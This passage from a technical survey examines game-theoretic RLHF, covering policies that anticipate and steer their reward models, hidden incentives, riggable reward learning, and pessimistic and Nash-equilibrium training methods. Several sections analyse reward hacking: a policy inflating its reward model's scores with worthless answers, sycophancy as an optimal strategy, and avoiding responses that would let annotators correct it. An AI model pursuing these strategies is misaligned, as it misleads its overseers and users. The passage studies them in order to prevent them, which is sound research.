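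In an invented example of how that can happen, a policy writes long answers, which are worth 2, and short answers, which are worth 0. The reward model scores long answers 2 + φ and short answers 2 − φ. If a share p of the answers is long, the best fit is φ = 2(1 − p), so φ rises as the worthless short answers become more common. The table shows the case where 80% of the answers are long and φ is 0.4.

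| Answer | Score | Exact extra reward | Effective reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2.40 | −0.24 | 2.16 | 2 |
| Short | 1.60 | +0.96 | 2.56 | 0 |

The short answer is worthless and badly overrated, but it has the higher effective reward. The reward model can lower its score only by raising φ, which also raises the scores of the other 80%. The policy's best commitment is to write 25% short answers, which gives an average score of 2.25 but an average true utility of only 1.5. Standard training does better here because long answers score higher whenever φ is positive. The policy therefore ends up writing only long answers, and true utility reaches its maximum of 2.

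The problem arises because the reward model can't score both kinds of answer correctly. With a second parameter it could, and a language model with foresight would have nothing to exploit. The same limitation causes collapse under standard training, so a poor reward model makes training risky with or without foresight.

The first-order correction is safer in this respect than the exact term it approximates. It replaces the second factor with ‖∇r‖², which is never negative, so for squared error it always penalises overrated responses. In the example, it penalises the short answer four times as heavily as the long one. For pairwise comparisons, it does not always penalise overrated responses, because the second factor then also depends on the reference response and can be negative.

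Standard training can stop at a point where the steering term is not zero. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that developers could use the remaining term to detect collapse without knowing true utility. In the example, however, the steering term is still large when every answer is long, even though no other policy would be better for people. A nonzero steering term is evidence that the policy could raise its future score by changing, but the change may not be better for people.

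Annotator error can also lead the policy to favour bad answers. The first-order correction does not prevent this, because in practice U is whatever annotators report. Suppose a flattering but mistaken answer is worth 1, the reward model scores it 2, and annotators give it 4. The reward model overrates the answer relative to its true utility, so the correction should lower its reward. But the correction uses the annotators' score, which makes the answer appear underrated by 2, so it adds a bonus of 2‖∇r‖². Standard training would come to favour the same answer once the reward model had fitted the labels, so anticipating changes in the reward model doesn't create this problem. It does give the policy an incentive to find responses that mislead annotators before the reward model has learned to reward them.

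Gauthier and colleagues describe sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they seem to want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overestimating its responses. That description fits a foresighted policy better than a standard one, because only the foresighted policy's training accounts for the effect of steering the reward model.

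They accept that every reward model is misspecified, because networks are finite and labels are noisy, so a higher payoff for the leader doesn't imply higher true utility. They don't claim that foresight makes the reward model accurate. They argue that the reward model is reliable where it has plenty of data and unreliable elsewhere, and that standard training pushes the policy towards the unreliable regions. A policy that accounts for its effect on the reward model would stay where the scores are reliable, which stops the errors from growing.

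This argument works when the policy's responses resemble each other. In the ten-dimensional simulation, every sample lies close to a single point, so raising one sample's score raises the average and the second factor is positive. A language model answers very different prompts, and lowering the score of a response to one prompt could raise scores on many others. The experiment with Llama didn't measure how often that happens. It also couldn't test whether foresight misleads annotators, because it used a fixed calculation in their place.

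### The case for leaving the incentive hidden

Some alignment researchers had treated the missing term as a safety feature. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their results by changing the data they will face. A news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks could raise its score by making better predictions or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. The incentive to drive readers away is *present* whenever doing so would raise the score, and it is *hidden* if the training method would not lead the system to act on it.

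A *myopic* method, which counts only immediate results, hides the incentive to change the data, because doing so can help only later. In these terms, standard iterated RLHF hides the policy's incentive to change its reward model, and FPO reveals it.

Krueger and colleagues found that the incentive is easy to reveal by accident. In one of their tests, a system predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and lowers the error later. Systems trained with ordinary gradient descent kept predicting zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This favors copies whose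 earlier predictions made their present task easier, and it often produced systems that predicted more than 0.5 for the second number. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

The same could happen in co-training without any steering term. If a developer launches several runs in which each policy shapes its own reward model, then keeps the run with the highest final score, the developer is selecting for policies that led their reward models to give inflated scores. Using an independent human evaluation to choose between runs would remove most of this selection pressure.

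Krueger and colleagues tested a countermeasure called context swapping, which rotates systems through separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from the changes it caused. It worked in their simple tests but failed in the recommender. The equivalent in co-training would be to score each policy with a reward model trained on another policy's responses.

Hiding an incentive does not necessarily prevent the behaviour, as Krueger and colleagues also point out. A myopic policy still changes its reward model, but its training ignores the direction of the change. Gauthier and colleagues blame this drift for collapse. The disagreement is therefore about whether an uncontrolled change is worse than one controlled by the policy's own score.

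### Rigged rewards

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. The paper calls the learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour affects which reward function it should expect to learn. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not change.

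Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Banking is easier and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, although asking the father would be better under either reward function. They prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the optimal agent choose a course of action that is worse than another under all of them.

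A leading policy is in the child's position because its payoff is its score under the reward model that its own responses produce. The policy that writes 25% short answers makes the same kind of sacrifice. At any fixed positive φ, it would score higher by writing only long answers, but its short answers lead to a larger φ.

An agent can also gain by not learning about its reward function. In a simulated version of the example, both parents would say "doctor", and an agent that asks neither remains undecided between the two careers. The agent therefore avoids both parents and goes to the banker's money. This scores 4.9 by its own undecided measure but −0.1 under the correct reward function. An agent that accepted the mother's answer would have earned 0.9. A foresighted policy could likewise avoid responses that would lead annotators to lower its scores, even if developers most need to see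 those responses.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy in which the agent maximises the reward function it would have learned under some fixed default behaviour. The agent's actual behaviour then cannot change the target. In RLHF, this would mean fitting the reward model only to responses from the reference policy. The steering term would vanish, and the language model would have no incentive to manipulate the reward model. But the reward model would also become less accurate as the language model moved away from the reference policy, as a frozen reward model does.

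They acknowledge the conflict, noting that a learning process which people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who want to correct the reward model during training therefore have to accept that the policy can influence it. To check how foresight would lead the policy to use that influence, they could find responses that the reward model overrates through careful human evaluation, then compute the correction that foresight adds to the reward for each one. If many of these corrections are positive, training on them would reward the policy for repeating the errors.

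## What if the reward model is made the language model's worst case?

A policy trained to account for how its reward model will change can benefit from errors in its own favour. In the example of long and short answers, the policy wrote some worthless short answers because they led the refitted reward model to give higher scores. Some researchers remove this gain by changing the objective of the follower, the reward model. It must still fit the human judgements, but among the candidates that fit about equally well, training selects the one that scores the policy lowest. The policy, as leader, is trained to produce responses that score well even under that reward model.

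### The lowest score that fits the data

Suppose annotators have rated many familiar answers to a prompt but no unfamiliar ones. Two reward models can fit those ratings perfectly and still score the unrated answers differently.

| | Familiar answer | Unfamiliar answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 2 | 5 |
| Reward model B | 2 | 1 |

A developer who ends up with A will train the policy to write the unfamiliar answer, expecting a utility of 5, but will get 1 if B is right. Averaging the two reward models leads to the same choice, since the unfamiliar answer then scores 3. Against an adversarial follower, a policy that writes the unfamiliar answer with probability p is guaranteed only the lower of 2 + 3p and 2 − p, which is 2 − p. The policy therefore does best at p = 0, where its guaranteed value is 2.

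In general, let R be the set of reward models whose loss on the data is within a small margin of the lowest possible, and let V(π, r) be the policy's average score under reward model r. The leader's problem is

maximise, over π, the minimum of V(π, r) over r in R

If R contains a reward model that matches true utility, the policy's average true utility is at least the minimum, and in this sense the value is guaranteed.

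When the margin is zero, this is the weak Stackelberg equilibrium of a game in which the reward model only has to fit the data, so it is indifferent between A and B. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, where ties are broken in the policy's favor, the policy would get 5.

The policy gains nothing by steering such a follower. It can change which member of R the follower picks, but the follower switches only to a member that scores the new policy lower than the previous member would. This holds while the data are fixed. If annotators label the policy's new responses and developers add those labels to the data, R changes, and the policy can gain by influencing R.

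Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example with comparisons instead of ratings. Three responses a, b and c have true utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain a single comparison, in which a beat b. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Here, any policy that never writes b minimises the DPO loss, however it splits the remaining probability between a and c. One such policy gives a and c half each, for an average true utility of 0.5, down from 0.675 under the reference policy, which gives a, b and c 45%, 45% and 10%.

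Liu and colleagues' method has the policy play against a reward model that minimises the sum of its loss on the preference data and the score it gives the policy's responses. This reward model gives c a low score, because no comparison in the data penalises it for doing so. Liu and colleagues show that under some conditions the method amounts to adding to DPO an imitation term that pulls the policy towards responses that people preferred. In the example, the policy then writes only a. It would do the same if c were the best response, because the data would be the same in both cases.

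### A guarantee from offline reinforcement learning

The Stackelberg form of this idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log of earlier decisions and can't try anything new. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called ATAC in which the policy, or actor, leads. The follower is a critic, a function f that estimates the long-run value of each action. The two problems are

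leader: maximise L(π, f^π) over π

follower: f^π minimises L(π, f) + β · E(π, f) over f

L is the average amount by which the values the critic assigns to the policy's actions exceed those it assigns to the logged ones. E, the Bellman error, measures how far the critic's value for each logged action is from the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. A small β therefore makes the critic more pessimistic, and a large one keeps it closer to the data.

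Earlier methods had minimised the policy's own value, which Cheng and colleagues call absolute pessimism. ATAC minimises the policy's advantage over the policy that collected the data, or *relative pessimism*. The difference matters because a policy that copies the data-collecting one has an advantage of exactly zero under every critic. A short proof then shows that the leader's solution is never worse than the data-collecting policy:

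1. The true value function has no Bellman error, and it is one of the functions the critic could pick. The critic's choice therefore makes L no higher than the truth would, so L never overstates the policy's real improvement on the data-collecting policy.
2. Copying the data-collecting policy gives L = 0.
3. The leader's best policy gets at least 0, so its real improvement is at least 0 too.

The argument holds for any β ≥ 0. At β = 0 the critic doesn't use the rewards and the policy only imitates the log, which is a safe but modest goal. The proof assumes that the critic can represent the true value function and that the data-collecting policy is among those the leader can choose. With a finite log, the guarantee loosens by an error that shrinks as the log grows, provided β grows more slowly than the number of samples. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, for a well-chosen β, ATAC competes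 with any policy whose behaviour the log covers well.

They tested ATAC on D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots. On a hopping robot with a log of mixed medium and expert behaviour, ATAC scored 111.9 and a version with absolute pessimism scored 46.5, both medians of ten runs. The policy that collected the data scored 64.7. In another hopping task, ATAC beat the data-collecting policy with β anywhere from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism worked only in a narrow range of β.

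The guarantee did not hold in every task. With logs of human demonstrations, neither ATAC nor the rival methods improved on the demonstrators, and in one task the score fell from 86.1 to 0.1. The theorem assumes an optimiser that finds good policies against every critic, which gradient training of neural networks doesn't ensure.

ATAC's actor improves its score against the current critic and leaves out the steering term. That term is generally not zero, because the follower also minimises the Bellman error, which makes the game general-sum. Zhou and Qu (2023), in *Stackelberg Batch Policy Learning*, argue that such methods overlook their own leader-follower structure, and they train the leader with the total derivative instead. They report results that match or beat those of earlier methods. Their leader's payoff is the policy's own value, so they give up relative pessimism and the simple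 proof that comes with it.

### Self-Play with Adversarial Critic

Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, adapted the method to language models under the name SPAC. The policy leads again, and the critic is now a reward model f:

maximise L(f̂, π) over π, subject to f̂ ∈ argmin L(f, π) + λ · E(f) over f

L is the average score of the policy's new responses minus the average score of the reference policy's responses to the same prompts. E is the usual loss on human comparisons, so λ has the same role as β. Comparisons don't fix the overall level of the scores, so a follower that minimised only the policy's score could lower it without limit by lowering every score equally. Subtracting the reference policy's score prevents this because an equal change to every score leaves the difference unchanged.

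The theoretical algorithm runs for T rounds. In each round it finds the critic f that minimises L + λE for the current policy, then multiplies the probability of each response by exp(f/η) and rescales, where η sets the step size. It returns a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random.

This policy update also leaves out the steering term, but that does no harm here. Because E doesn't depend on the policy, the policy and critic are in effect playing a zero-sum game in which the policy raises L + λE and the critic lowers it, and the steering term vanishes in such a game.

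Ji and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mixture's average true utility falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant times

C · κ · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R · √(c/T)

Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and R is the largest score allowed. The last term accounts for stopping after T rounds, and c is the KL divergence between the best policy and the initial one. The theorem assumes that true utility is one of the candidate reward models.

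The factor κ reflects how little can be learned from a lopsided comparison. If people choose one response almost every time, their choices don't show whether it is better by four points or by six. When scores can reach 5, κ is about 150.

C measures coverage. Each candidate reward model has a mean squared error in its score gaps on two kinds of pairs: two reference responses, or one response from the best policy and one from the reference policy. C² is the largest ratio, over all candidates, of the error on the second kind of pair to the error on the first. If C is finite, a reward model that is accurate on the data can't be very wrong about the best policy. If C doubles, keeping the first term the same takes four times as many comparisons.

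This requirement is weak by the standards of the field, because the data need to cover only one optimal policy, whereas methods that fit a single reward model and maximise it need data covering everything the policy might write. But the assumption could still fail badly for a language model. If the reference policy almost never produces the best response, C may be enormous and the guarantee very weak.

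#### The practical version

Keeping a separate critic in memory is expensive, and nobody can rescale the probabilities of all possible responses exactly. Ji and colleagues avoid both problems with the substitution behind DPO. The update makes a response's score equal to η times the logarithm of how much more likely it has become, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. That number cancels in every difference between scores. The algorithm can therefore skip the critic and choose the next policy directly, by minimising

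η · (average log-ratio on the policy's current responses − average log-ratio on the data set's responses) + λ · (loss on the comparisons)

where a response's log-ratio is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its current one. The first part makes the policy less likely to repeat what it has just written, relative to the responses in the data. This is how pessimism appears once the critic is gone. The second part resists the change wherever the comparisons favour the policy's habits. With a single round and a very large λ, SPAC becomes DPO. With λ = 0 it becomes SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer given demonstrations to its own output.

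In the 2024 experiments, Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 60,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. They split the data into three rounds, so SPAC and DPO both used each comparison twice. The table gives percentages on two of the six benchmarks and the average over all six.

| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (mathematics) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.0 | 39.7 | 60.1 |
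| DPO | 49.5 | 36.0 | 62.0 |
| SPIN, first round | 57.7 | 39.0 | 62.7 |
| SPIN, third round | 54.0 | 34.9 | 60.6 |
| SPAC, first round | 54.4 | 38.7 | 63.1 |
| SPAC, third round | 55.8 | 40.9 | 64.5 |

SPAC leads DPO by 2.5 points on average, and nearly three quarters of that lead comes from the two benchmarks shown. SPIN got worse with further rounds while SPAC improved, which suggests that pushing a policy away from its own output works better when human or GPT-4 comparisons limit the push. But each method ran with only one random seed, so a gap of a point or two may be due to chance.

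These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, not whether the policy's score was drifting away from true utility, which is the failure that pessimism is meant to prevent. The experiment also departs from the theorem. The theorem requires a λ that grows with the square root of the amount of data, but Ji and colleagues found such values numerically unstable, so they set λ to 1 and smoothed the first part of the objective instead. They also tested the policy from each round, not the random mixture that the theorem covers.

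### A worst case over preferences

Pessimism can also apply to the preference labels themselves. In Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO), which Chu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, the policy leads and the follower picks any preference distribution within a distance ε of the observed one. The policy has to do well even if the labels are wrong in the most damaging way that ε allows.

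SGPO measures this with the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. If the distributions were heaps of sand, the work would be the amount of sand moved times how far it travels. For preference data, suppose that reversing a label counts as a move of length 1. Reversing 5% of the labels then takes 0.05 units of work. If replacing a response with a similar one counts as a move of length ½, doing that to 10% of the comparisons also takes 0.05 units. A *Wasserstein ball* of radius 0.05 contains every distribution within that distance of the original, and the follower can concentrate its changes on the few comparisons that the policy depends on most.

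Chu and colleagues prove that the policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy, is of order ε within the ball, so halving ε halves the bound. The bound is useful when labels are noisy but roughly right. It doesn't apply if the true preferences lie outside the ball.

Chu and colleagues built the SSAPO training method for a setting where label errors are especially likely. It starts from 2,000 human-labelled comparisons, about a thirtieth of the usual number, and the language model labels further responses itself. Each round trains on judgements from the previous one, so an early mistake can spread. SSAPO therefore reweights the model's labels towards the worst case in every round before training on them. They report strong win rates against GPT-4 on several benchmarks within three rounds.

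A win rate for the whole method doesn't show how much the adversarial step contributed, since self-labelling alone adds a lot of training data. Also, if the model prefers flattery in every comparison where flattery is an option, reweighting those comparisons won't correct any of their labels. A wide enough ball would include distributions with those labels reversed, but also many others in which correct labels are reversed.

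### When the order of play matters

In a worst-case method, either the policy can commit first, which gives a max-min problem, or the reward model can, which gives a min-max problem. The two problems have the same value if a saddle point exists. Liu and colleagues prove that the values are equal for their method under regularity conditions. The practical version of their method relies on this equality because it solves the problem in the reverse order, finding the worst-case reward model first and then the policy that responds to it.

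Without a saddle point, reversing the order can remove the guarantee. In the next example, a prompt has a brief answer and a thorough one, annotators have rated neither, and two reward models fit the data.

| | Brief answer | Thorough answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 4 | 0 |
| Reward model B | 0 | 4 |

If the policy leads, it writes each answer half of the time and averages a reward of 2 under either reward model. If the reward model leads, the policy responds to a known reward model and writes the answer worth 4. This value is higher but not guaranteed, because the other reward model may be the correct one, and the answer would then be worth 0. Developers want a policy that is safe whichever reward model is right, so the policy has to lead.

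A third reward model that scored both answers at 2 would make the two orders equal in value. But it would have to be among the candidates, and a neural network of a fixed size may not be able to reproduce the average of two other networks.

Alternating full updates would cycle here. The policy writes brief answers under A, the follower switches to B, the policy changes to thorough answers, and the follower switches back to A. Each of these policies is guaranteed 0, while choosing between them at random with equal probability guarantees 2. This is why SPAC's theorem concerns a mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

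*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) proposes APO, a method that alternates between training the policy and the reward model. The payoff is the average score of the policy's responses minus the average score of "golden" responses, which annotators supply as examples of good answers. The policy raises this payoff under a KL limit, and the reward model lowers it while staying close to the human comparisons. The formula puts the reward model first, but in training each player updates for one epoch while the other stays fixed. Neither update accounts for how the other player will respond, so neither player really leads, and a point where both stop changing would be closer to a Nash equilibrium than to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

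Apart from the order of moves, APO differs from SPAC mainly in its baseline. Its reward model trains on pairs in which a golden response is always marked as better than a sampled one, and on the original human comparisons, which are weighted separately. It can therefore keep adapting to the policy without new human labels. But if the policy writes something that people would prefer to the golden response, the reward model learns to score it lower unless the human comparisons outweigh the golden-response pairs. In experiments with Alpaca and LLaMA-2 models, APO improved on common alignment methods in helpfulness and harmlessness with the same amount of preference data. Those methods weren't adversarial, so the gains are evidence for adversarial training but not for either order of play.

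### How much pessimism is enough?

The guarantee holds only if the follower's set of reward models contains the true reward, which is a reason to make the set wide. But a wide set also contains reward models that are far too harsh, and a policy trained to do well under them gives up good responses.

Suppose a familiar answer is worth 2, and the best estimate for an unfamiliar one is 4. The reward model, as the follower, may choose any score within w of that estimate. The unfamiliar answer's worst-case score is therefore 4 − w, so the policy writes that answer if w is below 2.

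| Half-width w | Guaranteed value of unfamiliar answer | Answer written | True utility if unfamiliar answer is worth 3.5 | True utility if it is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Unfamiliar | 3.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | Unfamiliar | 3.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Familiar | 2 | 2 |

At w = 1, the set is too narrow if the answer is really worth 1. The policy is supposedly guaranteed 3 but gets 1, so the developer has the same problem as without pessimism, and a false sense of safety. At w = 3, the set contains the true value in both cases, but the policy loses 1.5 points when the estimate was nearly right.

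In SPAC, λ controls the width. By chance, some wrong reward model usually fits a finite set of comparisons slightly better than true utility does. If λ is too large, this small difference makes the follower nearly rule out true utility. The follower can choose reward models that clearly conflict with the comparisons if λ is too small. Ji and colleagues' theorem balances these errors by making λ proportional to √n, so quadrupling the number of comparisons doubles λ. The formula also contains C, which nobody knows for a real language model, so developers have to find λ by trial.

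Relative pessimism makes the trial safer. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting ATAC at β = 0, where the policy imitates the data, and raising β gradually while testing each policy in the real environment. In theory, no policy along the way is worse than the one that collected the data. For a language model, the tests would be human evaluations of its responses. But the guarantee is only relative to the reference policy, so if that policy flatters people, the new one can flatter them just as much without violating it.

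Even a well-chosen width has a drawback in co-training that it doesn't have with a fixed data set. A single rating of the unfamiliar answer could show whether it is worth 5 or 1, but a pessimistic policy avoids that answer, so annotators never see it and the follower's set never shrinks. Developers who retrain the reward model can prevent this by collecting some comparisons from a second policy that explores more, and using the pessimistic one for the responses that reach users.

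## When is a Nash equilibrium the better target?

Researchers usually aim for a Nash equilibrium when they train language models to compete at writing the response that people prefer. Both players have the same role, so there is no natural reason for either to move first. The case for a Stackelberg equilibrium has relied on the players having different roles, with the policy writing responses and the reward model adapting to them.

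### Two policies and one judge

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a *preference model*. A reward model scores one response at a time, whereas a preference model takes two responses to the same prompt, y and y′, and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′.

In the game, two policies π and π′ each answer every prompt. The payoff of π is P(π ≻ π′), the average probability that people prefer its response, and the payoff of π′ is 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The payoffs always add up to one, so the results for zero-sum games apply. The target is the policy that solves

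maximise, over π, the minimum of P(π ≻ π′) over π′

This policy wins at least half the time against any rival. No policy can guarantee more, because a rival can copy it and two identical policies each win half the time. Let v be the highest share of wins that π can guarantee. The players are interchangeable, so π′ can also guarantee v, which holds π to at most 1 − v. If players may randomise, the minimax theorem says that the most π can guarantee equals the least π′ can hold it to, so v = 1 − v and v is one half. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls such a policy a von Neumann winner, and credits a 2023 paper by Wang, Liu and Jin with first studying it as a target.

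The Nash equilibrium suits this game. Both players choose from the same set of policies and face the same judge, so any choice of leader would be arbitrary. The equilibrium's guarantee also holds whatever the rival does, so a developer doesn't have to predict the rival's reply or worry whether the rival believes a commitment. A player would gain nothing by leading, because the payoffs are constant-sum and a policy can already randomise over responses.

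Munos and colleagues abandon reward models partly because a single score per response can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A population can have such preferences even if each person ranks the three responses consistently.

The two targets can differ even when preferences contain no cycle. In one of their examples, a Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences perfectly and gives three responses the scores 0, 2.20 and 0.69. The policy must write the lowest-scoring response twice as often as the highest-scoring one. It gets its best average score, 0.73, by never writing the middle response. A policy that always writes the middle response scores 0.69 but wins 50.5% of comparisons with the policy that never does. The restriction is artificial, but a neural network can't set the probability of every response separately either.

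### Why the judge can stay fixed

Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model needs refitting much less than a reward model does. A reward model's score reflects how a response compares with the other responses in the training data, so it depends on the policy that wrote them. People's preference between y and y′, by contrast, does not depend on which policy produced the pair.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, refitting the model on a new policy's responses would not change it. The steering term would be zero, and there would be no reason to train a policy to anticipate changes in its judge. Munos and colleagues accept that a preference model trained on limited data will be more accurate for some responses than for others. They expect developers to be able to keep the model and add new comparisons to it, whereas a reward model would have to be relearned. But a policy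 that finds a kind of response the data covers poorly can exploit a preference model just as it can a reward model.

For this reason they add a KL penalty for each player:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ μ)

Here μ is the reference policy and τ is the weight of the penalty. The regularised game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium policy is now guaranteed a P_τ of at least one half against any rival, rather than a win in at least half of the actual comparisons. A rival that moves further from μ can therefore win more than half of the comparisons, with the excess over half being at most τ times the difference between the two policies' KL divergences from μ.

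Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy, by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling.
2. Find how often each possible response would beat the blend's responses.
3. Raise the blend's probability for each response according to that win rate.

Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the distance between the latest policy and the regularised equilibrium is at most proportional to 1/T. Many older methods guarantee this only for the average of all past policies, and using that average would mean storing many copies of a large model. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every response. For language models, they use a policy-gradient version without that guarantee.

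Munos and colleagues tested their approach on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Their best version trained against a blend of itself and the starting model, with a weight of 12.5% on the starting model. The judge preferred its summaries to those of an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a version that trained only against itself and 14.8% for one that trained only against the starting model. Munos and colleagues say that they did not aim to show that their approach is better than RLHF, because the two used different learned judges and they did little tuning. The comparison among their own versions is more informative, and the best results there came from an opponent that changed with the policy but not too quickly.

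### A leader that answers and a follower that revises

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the fixed preference model but change the order of play. The leader answers the prompt. The follower sees the prompt and the leader's answer, and writes a new answer that people should prefer. The leader is trained to give the answer that holds up best against this improvement:

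maximise, over π, the minimum over ω of the average of P(y ≻ y′)

where y comes from the leader π(x), and y′ comes from the follower ω(x, y). Each player also has its own KL penalty. Both players are policies, and the preference model stays fixed. The game therefore has little in common with co-training, in which the follower is the reward model, beyond the order of moves.

Pásztor and colleagues give several reasons for replacing the Nash equilibrium with a Stackelberg one. When two policies learn simultaneously, each has to adapt to an opponent that keeps changing, which can slow convergence. A follower that sees the leader's answer has a more stable task. A Nash policy has to randomise when no answer beats all the others, but some applications need consistent answers. Users also often reject a first answer and ask for another, which a follower is trained to provide.

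### The voting cycle

Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The table shows what percentage of people prefer each row's answer to each column's.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| B | 35% | 50% | 75% |
| C | 60% | 25% | 50% |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no answer beats both of the others. A reward model still has to rank them. If it is trained on equal numbers of each comparison, it ranks B first, because B wins 55% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 52.5% and C wins 42.5%. A policy that maximises this reward writes only B, although 65% of people prefer A to B. Without comparisons of A with C, the reward model ranks A first, and without comparisons of B with C, it ranks C first.

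The Nash policy writes A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against a rival that always writes A, it wins 0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% + 0.3 × 60% = 50% of the time. It also wins 50% of the time against a rival that always writes B or always writes C, and therefore against a rival that writes any mixture of the three.

The Stackelberg leader has to consider how the follower will reply to each answer. If the leader writes A, the follower writes C and the leader wins 40% of the time. If the leader writes B, the follower writes A and the leader wins 35%. If the leader writes C, the follower writes B and the leader wins 25%. The leader therefore always writes A and secures a 40% win rate, ten points less than the Nash policy.

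This doesn't contradict the theorem that a leader does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium, because that theorem assumes the follower observes the leader's policy. Here the follower observes the answer the leader drew from its policy, which Pásztor and colleagues note differs from the standard Stackelberg game.

| What the other player sees before answering | Best policy | Share it secures |
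|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 50% |
| The policy's probabilities | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 50% |
| The answer itself | Always A | 40% |

Randomising can't help the leader once the follower sees the answer, just as a random airport patrol can't surprise an attacker who sees where the police are. The Nash mixture would secure only 34.5% against such a follower, who would choose the reply that beats whichever answer was drawn.

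The order of commitment matters less here than the method's name suggests. The follower's best reply to A is C no matter how often the leader writes A, so its reply rule is the same for every leader. The leader's policy and this rule are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the follower sees the answer. The two methods give different policies because the second player has different information in each, not because the papers use different names for their solutions.

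The Nash policy also changes less when opinions are close and a small shift reverses which group is largest. If the two largest groups swap sizes, so that 35% rank A first and 40% rank B first, the Nash mixture changes to 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, while the Stackelberg leader switches entirely from A to B. Munos and colleagues make the same point against reward-maximising policies, and argue that a mixture better represents a population whose tastes differ. However, a person who asks once and gets C doesn't benefit from other people getting A.

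The follower is more useful when people can ask again. The next table shows how many people would have seen their favourite answer after one, two and three attempts. In the Stackelberg method, the follower revises each answer in turn, so everyone sees A, then C, then B.

| Attempts | Independent draws from the Nash policy | Leader, then follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 65% |
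| 3 | 68.5% | 100% |

Part of this advantage comes from not repeating answers. A Nash policy that avoided its earlier answers would also give all three answers by its third attempt. Real prompts have far too many possible answers to try them all, so a follower has to predict which kind of change is likely to help.

### How the two compare in experiments

Pásztor and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models in three ways: with their own method, with a version of Nash-MD, and with RLOO, a standard RLHF algorithm. A single network played both leader and follower, with a different prompt for each role. The follower's prompt contained the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. The follower's updates had five times the weight of the leader's so that the follower adapted faster.

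The preference model came from HelpSteer2, a collection of human ratings on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity. Pásztor and colleagues treated each quality as a separate voter and counted how many of the five favoured each response. For 57% of prompts, the resulting preferences contained at least one cycle among 20 responses. The table shows the win rates under this preference model.

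| Starting model | Leader against Nash | Follower against Nash | Follower against leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% |

The leader performed similarly to the Nash policy only with the smallest model, though Pásztor and colleagues summarise their results that way overall. With the two larger models, the leader clearly lost to the Nash policy, and even the follower only tied with it. In theory, a leader can at best tie with an exact Nash policy. In the voting cycle, for example, always writing A wins exactly 50% against the Nash mixture. A win rate near 37% suggests that the leader either chose answers the Nash policy would avoid or hadn't finished learning. Pásztor and colleagues note that the leader of the largest model was still improving when training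 stopped, and that putting less weight on the follower might help the leader.

The follower's 59.4% also reflects an advantage, because the follower sees a first attempt before it answers, while the Nash policy gets only one attempt. A fairer test gave each of the smallest models five attempts and counted the best one on each quality. Against the untrained model, which also got five, the Stackelberg method won 76.5% of the time and the Nash method 71.8%. With one attempt each, the figures were 73.8% and 72.6%. The ability to revise came from the Stackelberg training. When the Nash model received the same instruction to improve its own answers, it beat its first attempts only 49.3% of the time, while the Stackelberg follower beat them 60% of the time when it revised those same answers.

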